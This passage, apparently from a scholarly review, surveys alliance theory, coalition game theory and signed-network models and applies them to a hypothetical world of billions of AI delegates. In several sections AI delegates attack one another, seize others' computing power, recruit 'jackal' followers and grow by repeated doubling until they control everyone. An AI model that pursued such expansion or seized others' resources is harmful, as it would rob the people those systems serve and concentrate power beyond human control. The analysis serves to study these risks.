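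Another difficulty is that a government can adopt a belief about defence to justify a decision it has already made. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking Germany's western fortifications would be slow and bloody, but told Chamberlain that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concluded that the French wish to pass the buck had partly shaped these estimates, though they still thought French leaders sincerely expected to hold Germany off with British help. But if policy can shape beliefs as well as result from them, finding a belief alongside the policy it is supposed to produce is only weak evidence for the theory.

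### Those who join the aggressor

Chain-ganging and buck-passing are both mistakes by states that want to keep what they have. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, complained that Christensen and Snyder had ignored states that wanted more, such as Italy and Japan before the Second World War. These states expected to gain from Germany's victories, so they were neither following an ally to survive nor hoping that others would stop Germany.

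Schweller argued mainly against Stephen Walt, who had found that states usually balance against whoever threatens them most and rarely bandwagon. Walt had studied only states that faced a serious threat, and had defined bandwagoning as giving in to it. Schweller replied that states balance to avoid losses but usually bandwagon to make gains, and may do so even when no one threatens them. He used the term "jackals" for states that follow a powerful aggressor for a share of the spoils. In 1805, for example, Napoleon promised to increase Bavaria's power in return for the support of 20,000 Bavarian troops. Hitler let several countries take territory so that they would not join a coalition against him. Schweller described jackals' behavior as predatory buck-passing, because they leave most of the fighting to the aggressor.

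Schweller believed bandwagoning was more common than Walt had suggested, but he supported this with a long list of examples and did not count how often states bandwagoned or balanced. Ruggiero has since estimated from disputes between 1816 and 2014 that countries do bandwagon. He also found that economic ties make outsiders less willing to join a war, which keeps wars smaller but encourages more attacks because attackers have fewer opponents to fear.

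If Schweller is right, a first strike can pull in allies through greed as well as fear. An aggressor among AI delegates could offer its followers a share of captured computing power, which is easier to divide than territory. Each success would attract more followers and make the next success easier. The same process can help defenders. Schweller observed that states may "pile on" to a stronger coalition that supports the existing order, and among billions of delegates such a coalition might grow quickly enough to stop an attacker.

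An aggressor can also drive away its own followers. According to Schweller, the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. An aggressor that wants to keep its jackals must convince them that it will not turn on them later, and this gets harder as it grows stronger.

### Whether an ally really has no choice

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, rejected both the logic of chain-ganging and its most famous example, the First World War. He drew on research into alliance restraint, in which one ally tries to talk another out of a military policy. Pressman, in *Leashes or lemmings?*, had found that such efforts occur and sometimes succeed.

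When two allies depend on each other, the reckless one usually needs help sooner, because it will be the first to fight. It therefore has to care whether that help will come at once and in full. Its partner may be unable to threaten complete abandonment, but it can credibly threaten to arrive late, send less, or refuse to support the ally's wider aims. Each ally therefore has some power over the other. Mutual dependence drags a state into war only if its ally is willing to gamble that help will come, or if events move too fast for the two to bargain.

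Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that Tierney had misread them. They had set out to explain why European wars spread across the whole continent, and had never claimed that alliances take away states' ability to choose and start wars nobody chose. This makes their theory more defensible but narrower. It may explain why a war between two delegates would spread to their allies, but it doesn't explain the initial attack. Tierney put more weight on whether the states involved are hawks or doves. A hawkish ally may welcome the war rather than be dragged into it.

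Scholars also distinguish entrapment from entanglement, which is broader. An alliance entangles a state when it draws the state into a conflict it would otherwise have avoided, even one it had clearly promised to join. The alliance entraps the state only if the war is over an ally's interests that the state does not share. According to a review by H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, an alliance could entangle a state by putting its reputation at stake, leading its officials to adopt the ally's interests as their own, provoking adversaries or emboldening the ally. None of these requires the ally to be vital to the state's survival, so a minor ally could entangle a powerful state even where chain-ganging is impossible.

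Tongfi Kim argued in 2011 that alliances entangle states but seldom entrap them, partly because a strong state can write its promises narrowly and refuse to help a reckless ally. *How to entrap your protector* answers such sceptics with the example of the Crimean War. In 1853 the Ottoman government faced Russian demands that it could neither accept nor resist alone, so it set out to draw in Britain. Britain had no treaty obligation to fight, but it could not let Russia control the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. It sent ships to the entrance of the straits, then through them. In November the Ottomans sent a weak fleet into the Black Sea against British advice, and the Russians destroyed it. British public opinion made retreat difficult, and in January 1854 the British navy entered the Black Sea.

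In this account the protector was far stronger than its ally, and its commitment grew in small steps, each making the next harder to refuse. A vague promise can therefore fail to protect a state from entrapment, contrary to what Snyder's dilemma suggests, because it may leave no clear point at which to stop. The interpretation depends on one case, and Britain's own interest in the straits makes it hard to tell how much the Ottoman strategy mattered.

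According to Rubin (2026), one case in which a state may justifiably break a promise of defence to escape entrapment is when it reasonably believes that entrapment is likely and imminent, and it cannot reduce the danger by warning its ally. A delegate could use such a rule only if its promise left room for judgement. A delegate that had bound itself irrevocably in code would have to fight even when Rubin's conditions were met.

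### Billions of allies

Chain-ganging, as Waltz described it, requires allies that matter to one another's survival. Losing one member halves the strength of an alliance of two equals, but takes only a thousandth from an alliance of a thousand. If eight billion delegates were roughly equal and independent, the loss of any one would make almost no difference to the security of the rest, so they could easily refuse to join its war. A reckless delegate would usually fight alone, or with a few others that depended on it for a special reason, such as guarding the same building.

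The same fact makes buck-passing more likely. When no victim matters much to anyone else, nobody has a strong reason to fight for it, and each delegate can assume that its own help would change nothing. Suppose that an attacker starts with the strength of one delegate and doubles in size every round by taking over others. After 20 rounds it has about a million delegates, roughly 0.013 per cent of the total. After 30 rounds it has about 13 per cent, and three more doublings would give it everybody. To stop it early, the other delegates would have to act while the threat still looked trivial, when each would find it easier to wait. This danger depends on whether an attacker can use what it captures, as Hopf's idea of cumulative power implies.

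Large blocs would bring back chain-ganging. Waltz observed that when two camps are closely balanced, a member that fails to support its side risks its own destruction. Suppose eight billion delegates split into two equal camps of four blocs, with a billion members in each bloc. If one bloc were defeated, its camp would lose a quarter of its strength, so the other three would have good reason to follow it into war. The individual delegates inside each bloc would still prefer to leave the fighting to others. A bloc would hold together only if something overcame that preference, such as automatic commitments or a supplier with control over all its members.

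Delegates that could defend themselves, or do serious damage after being attacked, would have less reason to form such blocs. Christensen and Snyder similarly expected powers with secure nuclear arsenals to be safe from conquest without allies, as the European powers seemed to be in the 1880s. They thought states with small, vulnerable arsenals might still need allies and so face the old dangers of alliances.

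Pooled defences could also make a tiny ally vital. If a bloc's members all relied on the same security software or shared access to one another's systems, an attacker that captured one delegate might reach all the others. Each member would then have to defend every other member, including one that had started the fight.

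## Game-theory models of coalitions against a dominant member

Theories of chain-ganging and buck-passing explain why a state might join a fight or avoid it, but not how much strength a coalition needs to win or whether its members would then turn on one another. To study such questions, game theorists specify what each actor has, wants and can do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor could do better by changing only its own.

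### Threats and counter-offers

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) models states that want as many resources as they can get but put their own survival first. A state's resources are also its military strength. The total is fixed, and nobody enforces agreements. A coalition that holds more than half of the total can always take whatever it wants from everyone else, without losses.

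Such a coalition may threaten to impose a new division of resources in which its members gain and the others lose. A threatened state can reply with a counter-offer, such as proposing a different winning coalition or handing some of its resources to one of the states threatening it.

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose defined two kinds of stability in a 1989 book. A system is system-stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It is resource-stable if the division of resources can change only because some economies do better than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) described a resource-stable system as frozen. A resource-stable system is always system-stable, but the reverse need not hold, because states may lose resources and still survive.

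A state's survival depends on whether it is essential, meaning that it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Suppose that A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80. A coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units to win, so any two states can defeat the third and all three are essential. If A and B threaten to eliminate C and take 150 each, C can give 30 units to A, which leaves A with 150, B with 100 and C with 50. A now has as much as the attack would have given it. A would like more, but B would be foolish to help, because a state with more than 150 could conquer the others alone. B and C cannot defeat A, since together they hold exactly half the units. The original division was system-stable, and the new one is resource-stable as well.

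Each of the three could save itself in this way, but not at the same price.

| Threatened state | Cheapest transfer | Division afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 units to B | 70, 150, 80 |
| B | 30 units to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| C | 30 units to A | 150, 100, 50 |

A, the strongest state, loses the most if the others combine against it, because it must then give a weaker state enough resources to bring that state up to half the total. If B or C is the target, A receives the transfer instead. A therefore has good reason to make sure that another state is threatened first.

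Now suppose that four states hold 100, 100, 90 and 10 units. Any two of the larger three can win without the smallest, and none of them can win with only the smallest's help. The smallest state is inessential because it never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Giving away its 10 units would not bring any other state near 150, so it cannot secure its safety that way, and the others can eliminate it and divide its resources.

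A weak state can still survive. If the four held 130, 70, 60 and 40, the smallest would be essential because it could join the largest to make 170. In a system of four where nobody holds more than half, the smallest member is essential only if it and the largest together hold at least half. A small state may therefore be safer with one very large state that needs a little help than with several medium-sized states that don't need it.

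In a later version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) compared their idealised world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. They had shown that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one imaginable world, but not that it does so in the real one.

### Three members or more

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, found that systems with a fixed total strength and two, three, four or five members can all be stable, and that three is the most stable number in one precise sense. The majority rule may explain why. Two states are safe from each other only if they are exactly equal, but three are all essential whenever each has less than half the total, so strength can shift a lot without endangering any of them. With four members, one can be inessential even when each has less than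 half.

Wagner also found that each type of system has at least one distribution of power that brings both peace and stability, and that the more stable of these distributions are unequal. This weakens the case for trying to make AI delegates safe by giving them equal power.

His most surprising result is that states may become less secure when they can make binding agreements. In his game, two states can attack a third, which can fight back against only one of them. The other attacker absorbs the victim's resources unopposed, until its partner has to turn on it to keep it from gaining more than half of all resources. The victim survives because its enemies cannot trust each other to divide the spoils. How much it keeps depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb resources and how quickly the others can redirect their forces. If two delegates could bind themselves in code to an exact division,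 as ARIA's proposals might allow, their victim would lose that protection. The same technology could also bind delegates to defend a victim.

Speed also determines whether a victim can save itself by giving up resources. Two other game theorists pointed out to Wagner that the victim would do better to give the unopposed attacker just enough to reach half the total. He replied that this works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the other attacker can make a counter-offer and join the victim. A delegate could probably transfer money or computing time before anyone reacted, but it could not transfer buildings or machinery that quickly.

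*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that systems with three great powers are more warlike than those with two or many, a much less comforting conclusion than Wagner's. Its three cases are the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, and when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize what it has. The first pattern is ordinary balancing, and the second is what we would expect under a majority rule once a state becomes too weak to matter. This result and Wagner's can both be right, because a system can have constant wars without losing a member. But three cases are too few to establish a general tendency.

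Pillage games, a related family of models, also suggest that few divisions of wealth are secure against every coalition. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) allowed agents to contribute unequally to a coalition's power. With three agents, it found at most six divisions in the core, the set of divisions that no coalition is both willing and able to overturn.

Most of these models let a state direct all its strength at one target. Özgüler (2013), in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, instead has each state divide its forces among all its rivals in peacetime. If every state pursues its own security vigorously and none is a hegemon, each pair of states ends up aiming equal forces at each other. If states A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units of force, A and B each aim 70 at the other, A and C each aim 50, and B and C each aim 30. Özgüler considered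 this balance precarious and harder to reach in a multipolar world than in a bipolar one. Three states can match one another in only one way, but four or more may have many ways and have to settle on one.

### When the stronger side can lose

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that distrust can protect a ruling group of three. In their model, the stronger side always wins and eliminates the losers. If no member is stronger than the other two combined, any pair can remove the third. But the weaker member of the pair knows that its partner would then remove it too, so it refuses to join.

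Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, dropped the assumption that the stronger side always wins. They had in mind struggles like the one after Lenin's death, in which Stalin joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Kamenev and Zinoviev, then turned on Bukharin. In their model, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, a side with 60 per cent of the strength wins 60 per cent of the time. With an exponent of 4, it wins about 84 per cent, and with a very large exponent it almost always wins. Whenever the exponent is above 1 and only two members remain, the stronger gains by attacking the weaker, so allies must expect to fight each other after a victory.

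They also let one member attack without first finding a partner. In an example with the same three members, their strengths are 120, 100 and 80 units, and the exponent is 4. In peace, each receives a share of the benefits equal to its share of the total strength.

| What happens | C's expected share |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the peace | 26.7% |
| B attacks A, and C joins B | 24.3% |
| B attacks A, and C stays out | 20.6% |

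C would turn down an invitation to attack A, because it prefers peace. But once B has attacked, peace is no longer possible, and if C stays out it will have to face the winner alone, who will probably be A. C therefore joins the war. B can foresee this and has a strong reason to attack, since its expected share rises from 33.3 to 59.2 per cent. C has promised B nothing and joins only because it fears what will happen if A wins, as in Waltz's account of chain-ganging.

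When outcomes are less certain, C may join an attack without being pushed. With an exponent of 2, its expected share from a joint attack is 27.0 per cent, slightly more than in peace, so it would agree in advance. Polborn and Polborn found that for most values of the exponent, no division among three members is stable. Stable divisions exist only for some intermediate values, and only if the three differ substantially in strength. They also found that a third member never joins the stronger side in a fight between the other two, and that a sufficiently weak third member always stays out.

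These results depend on two rules: losers get nothing, and nobody can give up resources to avoid a fight. The second rule excludes the transfers that saved C in Niou and Ordeshook's model.

### The gap between power and benefits

Even two actors with no allies can go to war when a deal would leave both better off. Scholars have long disagreed about whether equal strength makes war less likely. Some argue that it does, because it restrains both sides' demands. Others argue that a much stronger side might get its way without fighting, because the weaker side would be foolish to resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, showed that both arguments are incomplete, because a weaker state is more likely to accept any particular demand, but a stronger opponent will also demand more.

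In Powell's model, two states take turns to propose a division of territory, and either can accept, refuse or attack. A state is dissatisfied if, given its chance of winning and the cost of fighting, it would rather go to war than keep its present share. At most one state can be dissatisfied. If each knew the other's cost of fighting, the satisfied state would concede just enough to prevent an attack. If the satisfied state has to guess the other's cost, it may offer less and accept some risk of war.

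Powell calculated the probability of war between states that care only about expected gains. He assumed that each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to the value of the whole territory. If *d* is the gap between *p* and *q*, the probability of war is *d* − *d*² for gaps of up to one half and 25 per cent for larger gaps.

| First state's chance of winning | Its share of the territory | Gap | Probability of war |
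|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.3 | 21% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 25% |

The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but Powell found that war is always least likely when the division of benefits mirrors the division of power, provided neither state likes risk for its own sake. Equal power is therefore safest only if benefits are also equal. He suggested that earlier statistical studies conflicted partly because they did not account for existing benefits.

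This is a problem for proposals to give everyone a personal AI of similar strength. If property stayed as unequal as it is now, many pairs of people would have similar power but unequal benefits. AI delegates that could verify each other's costs of fighting would remove the uncertainty that leads to war in Powell's model, but the satisfied side would still have to make concessions.

According to Özgüler, Powell later studied three states and found no general tendency to balance. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) models states bargaining over a single policy that will apply to all of them. He found that a third party can undermine peace even when every state knows the others' strength and costs, and every agreement would hold.

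Suppose three equally strong states want the policy set at 0, 0.5 and 1, and each would lose 0.05 by fighting a war. The state at 0 could fight the middle state, with an even chance of a policy at 0 or at 0.5. Its expected loss would be 0.25 from the policy plus 0.05 from the war, or 0.30, so it would prefer that war to any compromise above 0.30. By the same reasoning, the state at 1 would reject any compromise below 0.70, so no compromise would satisfy both.

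War is avoidable in this example because the remaining state would have good reason to join in. A three-way war would raise the first state's expected loss to 0.55, so it would accept a policy of 0.5 if it expected the others to intervene. The threat of a wider war can therefore prevent war. But Gallop showed that war is still an equilibrium with some combinations of aims, strengths and costs. By contrast, if three states divide a good into private shares, they can always find a division they all prefer to war. Delegates might therefore find it easier to divide computing power than to agree on a rule that binds everyone.

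Gallop also noted that disputes among more than two states have led to war about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for disputes between two. This does not show that extra participants cause wars, since serious disputes are also more likely to attract them.

### Who bears the cost of defence

A coalition may be strong enough to stop an aggressor and still fail to act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out the simplest model of this in the 1980s as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone benefits if at least one member acts, but those who act bear a burden the rest avoid. Each member would act if it were sure nobody else would.

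Let *r* be the cost of acting as a fraction of its benefit, and *n* the number of players. A player who acts gets the benefit minus the cost. A player who waits gets the whole benefit if anyone else acts, and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, acting and waiting are equally good, so the chance that all *n* − 1 others wait must be *r*. Each player therefore waits with probability *r*^(1/(*n* − 1)), and the chance that nobody acts is *r*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If acting costs a tenth of its benefit, the results are as follows:

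| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 8 billion | about 0.00000003% | 2.3 | 10% |

The chance that nobody acts rises with group size but levels off at the ratio of the cost of acting to its benefit. If the cost is half the benefit, the chance rises from 25 per cent with two players towards 50 per cent in a very large group. These figures are reassuring only when one volunteer is enough, because an average of 2.3 volunteers could not stop an attacker if that took a million delegates.

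The game also has equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the rest rely on it. An agreement that names a first responder can therefore solve the problem without making the coalition stronger. Delegates could take turns as first responder, although an attacker that knew whose turn it was might strike that delegate first.

When members can contribute different amounts, the largest often pays the most. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). An alliance's power to deter protects every member, so each buys only as much defence as it wants for itself. For example, if a unit of shared defence costs 1, the unit that brings the total to *G* might be worth 60/*G* to a large member and 30/*G* to a small one. The large member then buys 60 units, and the small one adds nothing because it would have stopped at 30. Together they would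 do best with 90. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964 NATO's larger members tended to spend a greater share of their national income on defence than the smaller ones did.

By the same calculation, eight billion equal delegates, each valuing that unit at 1/*G*, would together buy only one unit of shared defence, although eight billion units would be best for the group. In practice, delegates would spend much more than this on protecting their own principals. But they would probably neglect defences that mainly benefit others, such as tracking down an attacker that had so far robbed only strangers.

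### Billions of small members

Eight billion equal delegates would all be essential in Niou and Ordeshook's sense, since any one of them could join exactly four billion others to create a majority. But this would protect each of them very little. A threatened delegate could not make itself safe by raising another delegate to half of the world's resources. It would have to assemble a rival majority, and hardly any of the possible members would need its help specifically.

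An actor is pivotal if its own choice decides the outcome. Suppose a coalition needs a majority, and every other delegate joins or stays out as if by tossing a fair coin. One delegate among 101 would be pivotal about 8 per cent of the time, and one among eight billion about once in 112,000 contests. If each of the others had a 51 per cent chance of joining instead of 50, the chance of being pivotal among eight billion would be a decimal with almost 700,000 zeros after the point. A delegate that cared only about changing the outcome would hardly ever have a reason to take part.

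Acting together changes this. If eight billion delegates each tossed a coin to decide whether to join, the number joining would usually be within about 90,000 of half. A million delegates who always moved together would therefore decide practically every contest, although they made up only 0.0125 per cent of the total. Others would then have a strong reason to form their own blocs, and the first bloc would lose its advantage as they did. If everybody ended up in three blocs, each with less than half of the total strength, every bloc would be essential again.

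That would protect the blocs but not their members. A majority inside a bloc could expel or rob the minority, unless it needed the minority's strength against outsiders. In the whole population, just over four billion delegates could likewise combine to take everything from the rest, and then a majority of the winners could do the same to the others. After 33 such rounds only two delegates would be left, each with exactly half of everything and so safe from the other. As in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a delegate that foresaw this would refuse to join the first attack unless it had reason to think the process would stop while it was still among the winners.

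### Growth, uncertainty and the cost of fighting

A division stays frozen only if the total number of units stays fixed. Suppose the state with 150 units in the division (150, 100, 50) grows by 10 per cent while the others grow by 5 per cent. It then has 165 units against their combined 157.5, so it can conquer both. The other two can foresee this, so they have a reason to stop it before it holds more than half the total. Ordeshook and colleagues extended the theory to cover growth, preventive war, geography and the costs of fighting.

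The majority rule also assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is. Under it, a coalition with 151 units always defeats one with 149, whereas in Polborn and Polborn's model with an exponent of 2, the larger coalition's chance of winning is less than 51 per cent. A transfer that brings an enemy to exactly half would then guarantee nothing. These models also give no advantage to whoever strikes first, so they leave out the fear of surprise attack that Jervis thought so dangerous in a crisis.

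The assumption that war uses up no resources matters most for weak states. In the system of 100, 100, 90 and 10, the larger states can eliminate the smallest, but they gain only 10 units. If fighting it would use up 15, they have no reason to attack, so the smallest state can survive even though no coalition needs it. Delegates with few resources and reasonable defences might be safe for the same reason, unless attackers could rob millions of them at once using only slightly more resources than it takes to rob one.

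However, higher costs do not always favour peace. Polborn and Polborn noted that higher costs may stop two players from fighting each other after they have eliminated a third, which makes it safer for them to join forces against it.

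## Network models of how blocs form and wars spread

Most of the game-theory models let any actor ally with any other, but real actors have particular friends and enemies, and they often choose sides based on whom their friends are fighting. Network models represent each actor as a point and each relationship as a tie between two points. Researchers have used them to study how friendships and quarrels turn into blocs, which sets of alliances deter attack, and how far fights spread.

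### Why friends and enemies sort into two camps

The psychologist Fritz Heider suggested in the 1940s that people feel strain when their friendships and hostilities conflict, for example when two of their friends hate each other. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary formalized this idea in 1956 by marking each friendly tie with a plus and each hostile tie with a minus. They called a triangle of actors balanced if the product of its three signs is positive.

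| Ties in the triangle | Product | Balanced? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three friendly | + | Yes | Three friends |
| Two friendly, one hostile | − | No | An actor whose two friends are enemies |
| One friendly, two hostile | + | Yes | Two friends with a common enemy |
| Three hostile | − | No | Three enemies, any two of whom could gain by combining |

In a complete network, where every actor has a tie to every other, Cartwright and Harary proved that only two patterns leave every triangle balanced: either all the actors are friends, or they form two camps, with friendship inside each camp and hostility between them. Any actor, A, divides the others into its friends and its enemies. For every triangle that includes A to be balanced, A's friends must be friends with each other, A's enemies must be friends with each other, and each friend of A must be an enemy of each of A's enemies.

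Balance is therefore not the same as peace, as Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) stress in their review, *Structural balance in complex networks*. Balance theory also conflicts with Deutsch and Singer's hope that cross-cutting ties would soften quarrels among many powers. Such ties create unbalanced triangles, in which a power's partner on one issue is friendly with its opponent on another, and the theory implies that these triangles tend to disappear under stress. The sociologist James Davis proposed a looser definition of balance that accepts triangles of three enemies. Under his definition, a network can settle into any number of hostile camps, which is closer to what most people mean by a multipolar world.

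Balance rarely arises by chance. Six countries have 15 ties between them, and each can be friendly or hostile. That gives 32,768 possible patterns, of which only 32 are balanced. So if real networks are balanced, some process must have made them that way.

### How a network reaches balance, or gets stuck

Antal, Krapivsky and Redner (2005), in *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, simulated two such processes. The first repeatedly picks a random triangle of actors and, if it is unbalanced, changes one tie to balance it. If two of an actor's friends are enemies, the two enemies become friends with probability *p*, and otherwise one of the two friendships turns hostile. If all three actors are enemies, two of them become friends. Each change can unbalance other triangles that share the altered tie.

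When *p* is one half or more, a large network almost always ends with everyone friends. When *p* is lower, any finite network eventually splits into two camps, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the number of actors. Until then relationships keep changing, but the share that are friendly stays fairly steady, at one half when *p* is one third. A network of eight billion actors, all tied to one another, would in practice never split into two camps.

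In the second process, a randomly chosen tie changes if this would reduce the number of unbalanced triangles in the whole network, half the time if the number would stay the same, and never if it would rise. The network now settles quickly, usually in universal friendship if more than about 65 per cent of ties were friendly at the start, and in two camps of nearly equal size if fewer than about 40 per cent were. Actors who consider the effects on all their relationships can thus divide into hostile blocs much sooner than actors who do not. Superintelligent delegates would presumably be closer to the actors who consider these effects.

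The second process can also get stuck. For example, suppose nine actors form three mutually hostile camps of three. The tie between two actors from different camps belongs to seven triangles, one for each possible third actor. Four are balanced because the third actor belongs to one of the two camps, and three are unbalanced because it belongs to the remaining camp. If the two enemies made peace, the three would become balanced but the four would become unbalanced, so the rule forbids it. The same is true of every other hostile tie, so the three camps persist. Antal and colleagues found that large networks with randomly chosen ties almost never got stuck. *Social Balance on Networks* (2022) later showed that stuck patterns are far more numerous than Antal and colleagues had established, and that a network can reach one from any start that is not too friendly.

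Kułakowski, Gawroński and Gronek proposed a model in which ties have a strength as well as a sign. Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance*, worked out how it behaves. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the friendliness between actors *i* and *j*, it changes at the rate

*dx*ᵢⱼ/*dt* = Σₖ *x*ᵢₖ*x*ₖⱼ.

The tie between *i* and *j* becomes friendlier for each actor *k* they agree about and more hostile for each one they disagree about. In a version with only three actors, the weakest tie in an unbalanced triangle reverses. If an actor has friendships of strength 3 and 2 with two actors whose mutual hostility has strength 1, those two make peace. If the friendships have strength 3 and 1 and the hostility has strength 2, the weaker friendship turns hostile.

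In a large network, the outcome depends on the average friendliness at the start. If it is above zero, nearly everyone ends up in one friendly group, and if it is zero or below, the network splits into two camps. Marvel and colleagues proved that this model almost never gets stuck before reaching one of these outcomes, but they assumed that feelings are mutual. *Social Balance and the Bernoulli Equation* (2017) dropped this assumption and found four factions instead of two, and members of two of them disliked their own side. If delegates could hide their intentions, they might often misjudge whether others returned their goodwill.

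### The alignments before 1914

Antal and colleagues used the years before the First World War as their example. The Three Emperors' League joined Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia in 1872 and again in 1881, leaving France isolated. Tension in the Balkans then set Germany's two partners, Austria-Hungary and Russia, against each other. Germany formed the Triple Alliance with Austria-Hungary and Italy in 1882, and its agreement with Russia lapsed in 1890. Russia allied with France between 1891 and 1894. Britain settled its differences with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which left two camps of three countries.

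This history fits the theory, but Antal and colleagues chose it as an illustration and did not run either of their processes on data from the period. Marvel and colleagues did not test Kułakowski's model on 1914 either. The camps were also less settled than they looked in 1907, since Italy stayed out of the war in 1914 and joined the other side a year later.

Broader evidence is mixed. *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024) found that relations between countries formed more balanced triangles than chance would produce in most five-year periods from 1911 to 1945. *Inference for Balance in Dynamic Signed Networks* (2026) found a similar excess among 195 countries over 150 months, though it was weaker after 2012. Vaccario and colleagues concluded that the evidence is strongest for single triangles and weakest for whole systems, and that results depend on how researchers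 measure balance. Countries seem to avoid unbalanced triangles, but the world has not generally divided into two camps.

### A landscape of possible alignments

In 1993 the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett asked a related question: given how well each pair of countries gets on, which side will each country choose? They estimated every pair's propensity to cooperate from such things as ethnic conflicts and border disputes. In their landscape theory, a country's frustration is

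*F*ᵢ = Σ *s*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is its propensity to work with country *j*, *s*ⱼ is the size of country *j*, and the sum runs over the countries in the opposite camp. A friend on the other side raises frustration and an enemy there lowers it. Suppose a country has a friend worth 20 and an enemy worth −30, and both belong to the same camp. If it joins them, its frustration is 0, and if it opposes them, its frustration is −10. It therefore opposes them, even though this means opposing its friend.

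In Axelrod and Bennett's model, countries switch sides one at a time whenever this lowers their frustration. Each possible alignment is a point on a landscape, and its height is the countries' total frustration, weighted by size. The countries move downhill until they reach the bottom of a valley, where none of them wants to switch. This process is guaranteed to end only if both countries in each pair feel the same way about each other. If a weak delegate wants protection from a strong one that would rather avoid it, the weak one could follow the strong one from camp to camp forever.

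Seventeen European countries can divide into two camps in 65,536 ways. Marvel and colleagues report that, with data from 1939, Axelrod and Bennett's landscape model put every country except Portugal on the side it took in the Second World War. Kułakowski's model, which Marvel and colleagues ran on the same data, misplaced Portugal and Denmark. Assigning each country by coin toss would match the landscape model's accuracy about once in 3,600 tries. Chance is a weak standard of comparison, though, because newspaper readers in 1939 could already have put Britain and Germany in opposite camps.

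Hatamian's *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* found that either allowing countries to be neutral or accounting for distance moves Portugal out of the Axis camp. The physicist Serge Galam raised a more basic objection, which concerns frustration. In physics, a system is frustrated when no arrangement can satisfy every pair at once, as in an unbalanced triangle. Galam's *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998) argued that the model Axelrod and Bennett built from their data contains no frustration, so most of their conclusions about instability do not follow. If he is right, the countries' likes and dislikes already divided them into two camps, leaving few conflicts for the model to resolve.

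### Alliance networks that resist attack

Balance theory and landscape theory explain who sides with whom, but not whether the resulting alliances keep anyone safe. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) addresses that question with a model in which an aggressor can attack together with any of its allies. The victim's allies defend it unless they have joined the attack. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders, so a γ above 1 means that defence has the advantage. A country is vulnerable if some attack on it would succeed.

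They call a network war-stable if no country is vulnerable, no two countries could make another vulnerable by forming a new alliance, and any country that dropped an alliance would become vulnerable. They prove that no network containing any alliances is war-stable, whatever the countries' strengths or weapons. A world without alliances is war-stable only if every country could hold off any two others on its own.

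A ring of five equal countries, numbered 1 to 5 and each allied with its two neighbours, shows the difficulty. If countries 3 and 5 also form an alliance, country 3 can lead 2, 4 and 5 against country 1, whose only two allies are now among the attackers. Country 1 is safe only if it can beat all four alone, in which case it doesn't need its alliances and will drop them. Because alliances take resources to maintain, countries keep only those they need, and this leaves too few to deter a new coalition.

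Trade changes the result by giving countries a reason to keep more partners than defence alone requires, and by making them lose trade if they attack a partner. Suppose many equal countries each have *d* trading partners, and each would lose more in trade by attacking a partner than it could gain by conquest. Jackson and Nei showed that the network is then stable if γ is at least (*d* + 1)/(*d* − 1). The required defensive advantage is 22 per cent with 10 partners each, and only 2 per cent with 100.

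If the gains from conquest are large enough to tempt trading partners to attack each other, stability depends on how many partners countries share, because a country's partners can combine against it if they are also partners with each other. If no two countries share more than *k* partners, the network is stable when γ is at least (*d* + 1)/(*d* − *k* − 1). When each country has 10 partners, the threshold is about 1.6 if countries share at most two and 2.75 if they share up to five. Close-knit groups therefore offer less protection against betrayal than more widely spread ties.

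The historical record is consistent with this account. According to Jackson and Nei, countries had 2.5 alliances on average between 1816 and 1950, and about 30 per cent of alliances disappeared within five years. From 1951 to 2003 the average was 10.5, and only 5 per cent disappeared as quickly. Over the same period, trade grew enormously and wars became much rarer. But nuclear weapons, wealth and democracy also spread, and Jackson and Nei acknowledged that this makes the theory hard to test directly. Between 1950 and 2000, neighbouring countries that traded more with each other fought less, though the relationship was not statistically significant in several of their stricter tests.

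They also found that real coalitions look little like the tidy camps of balance theory. Of 95 wars with at least three countries on one side, none was fought between two fully allied groups of three or more countries.

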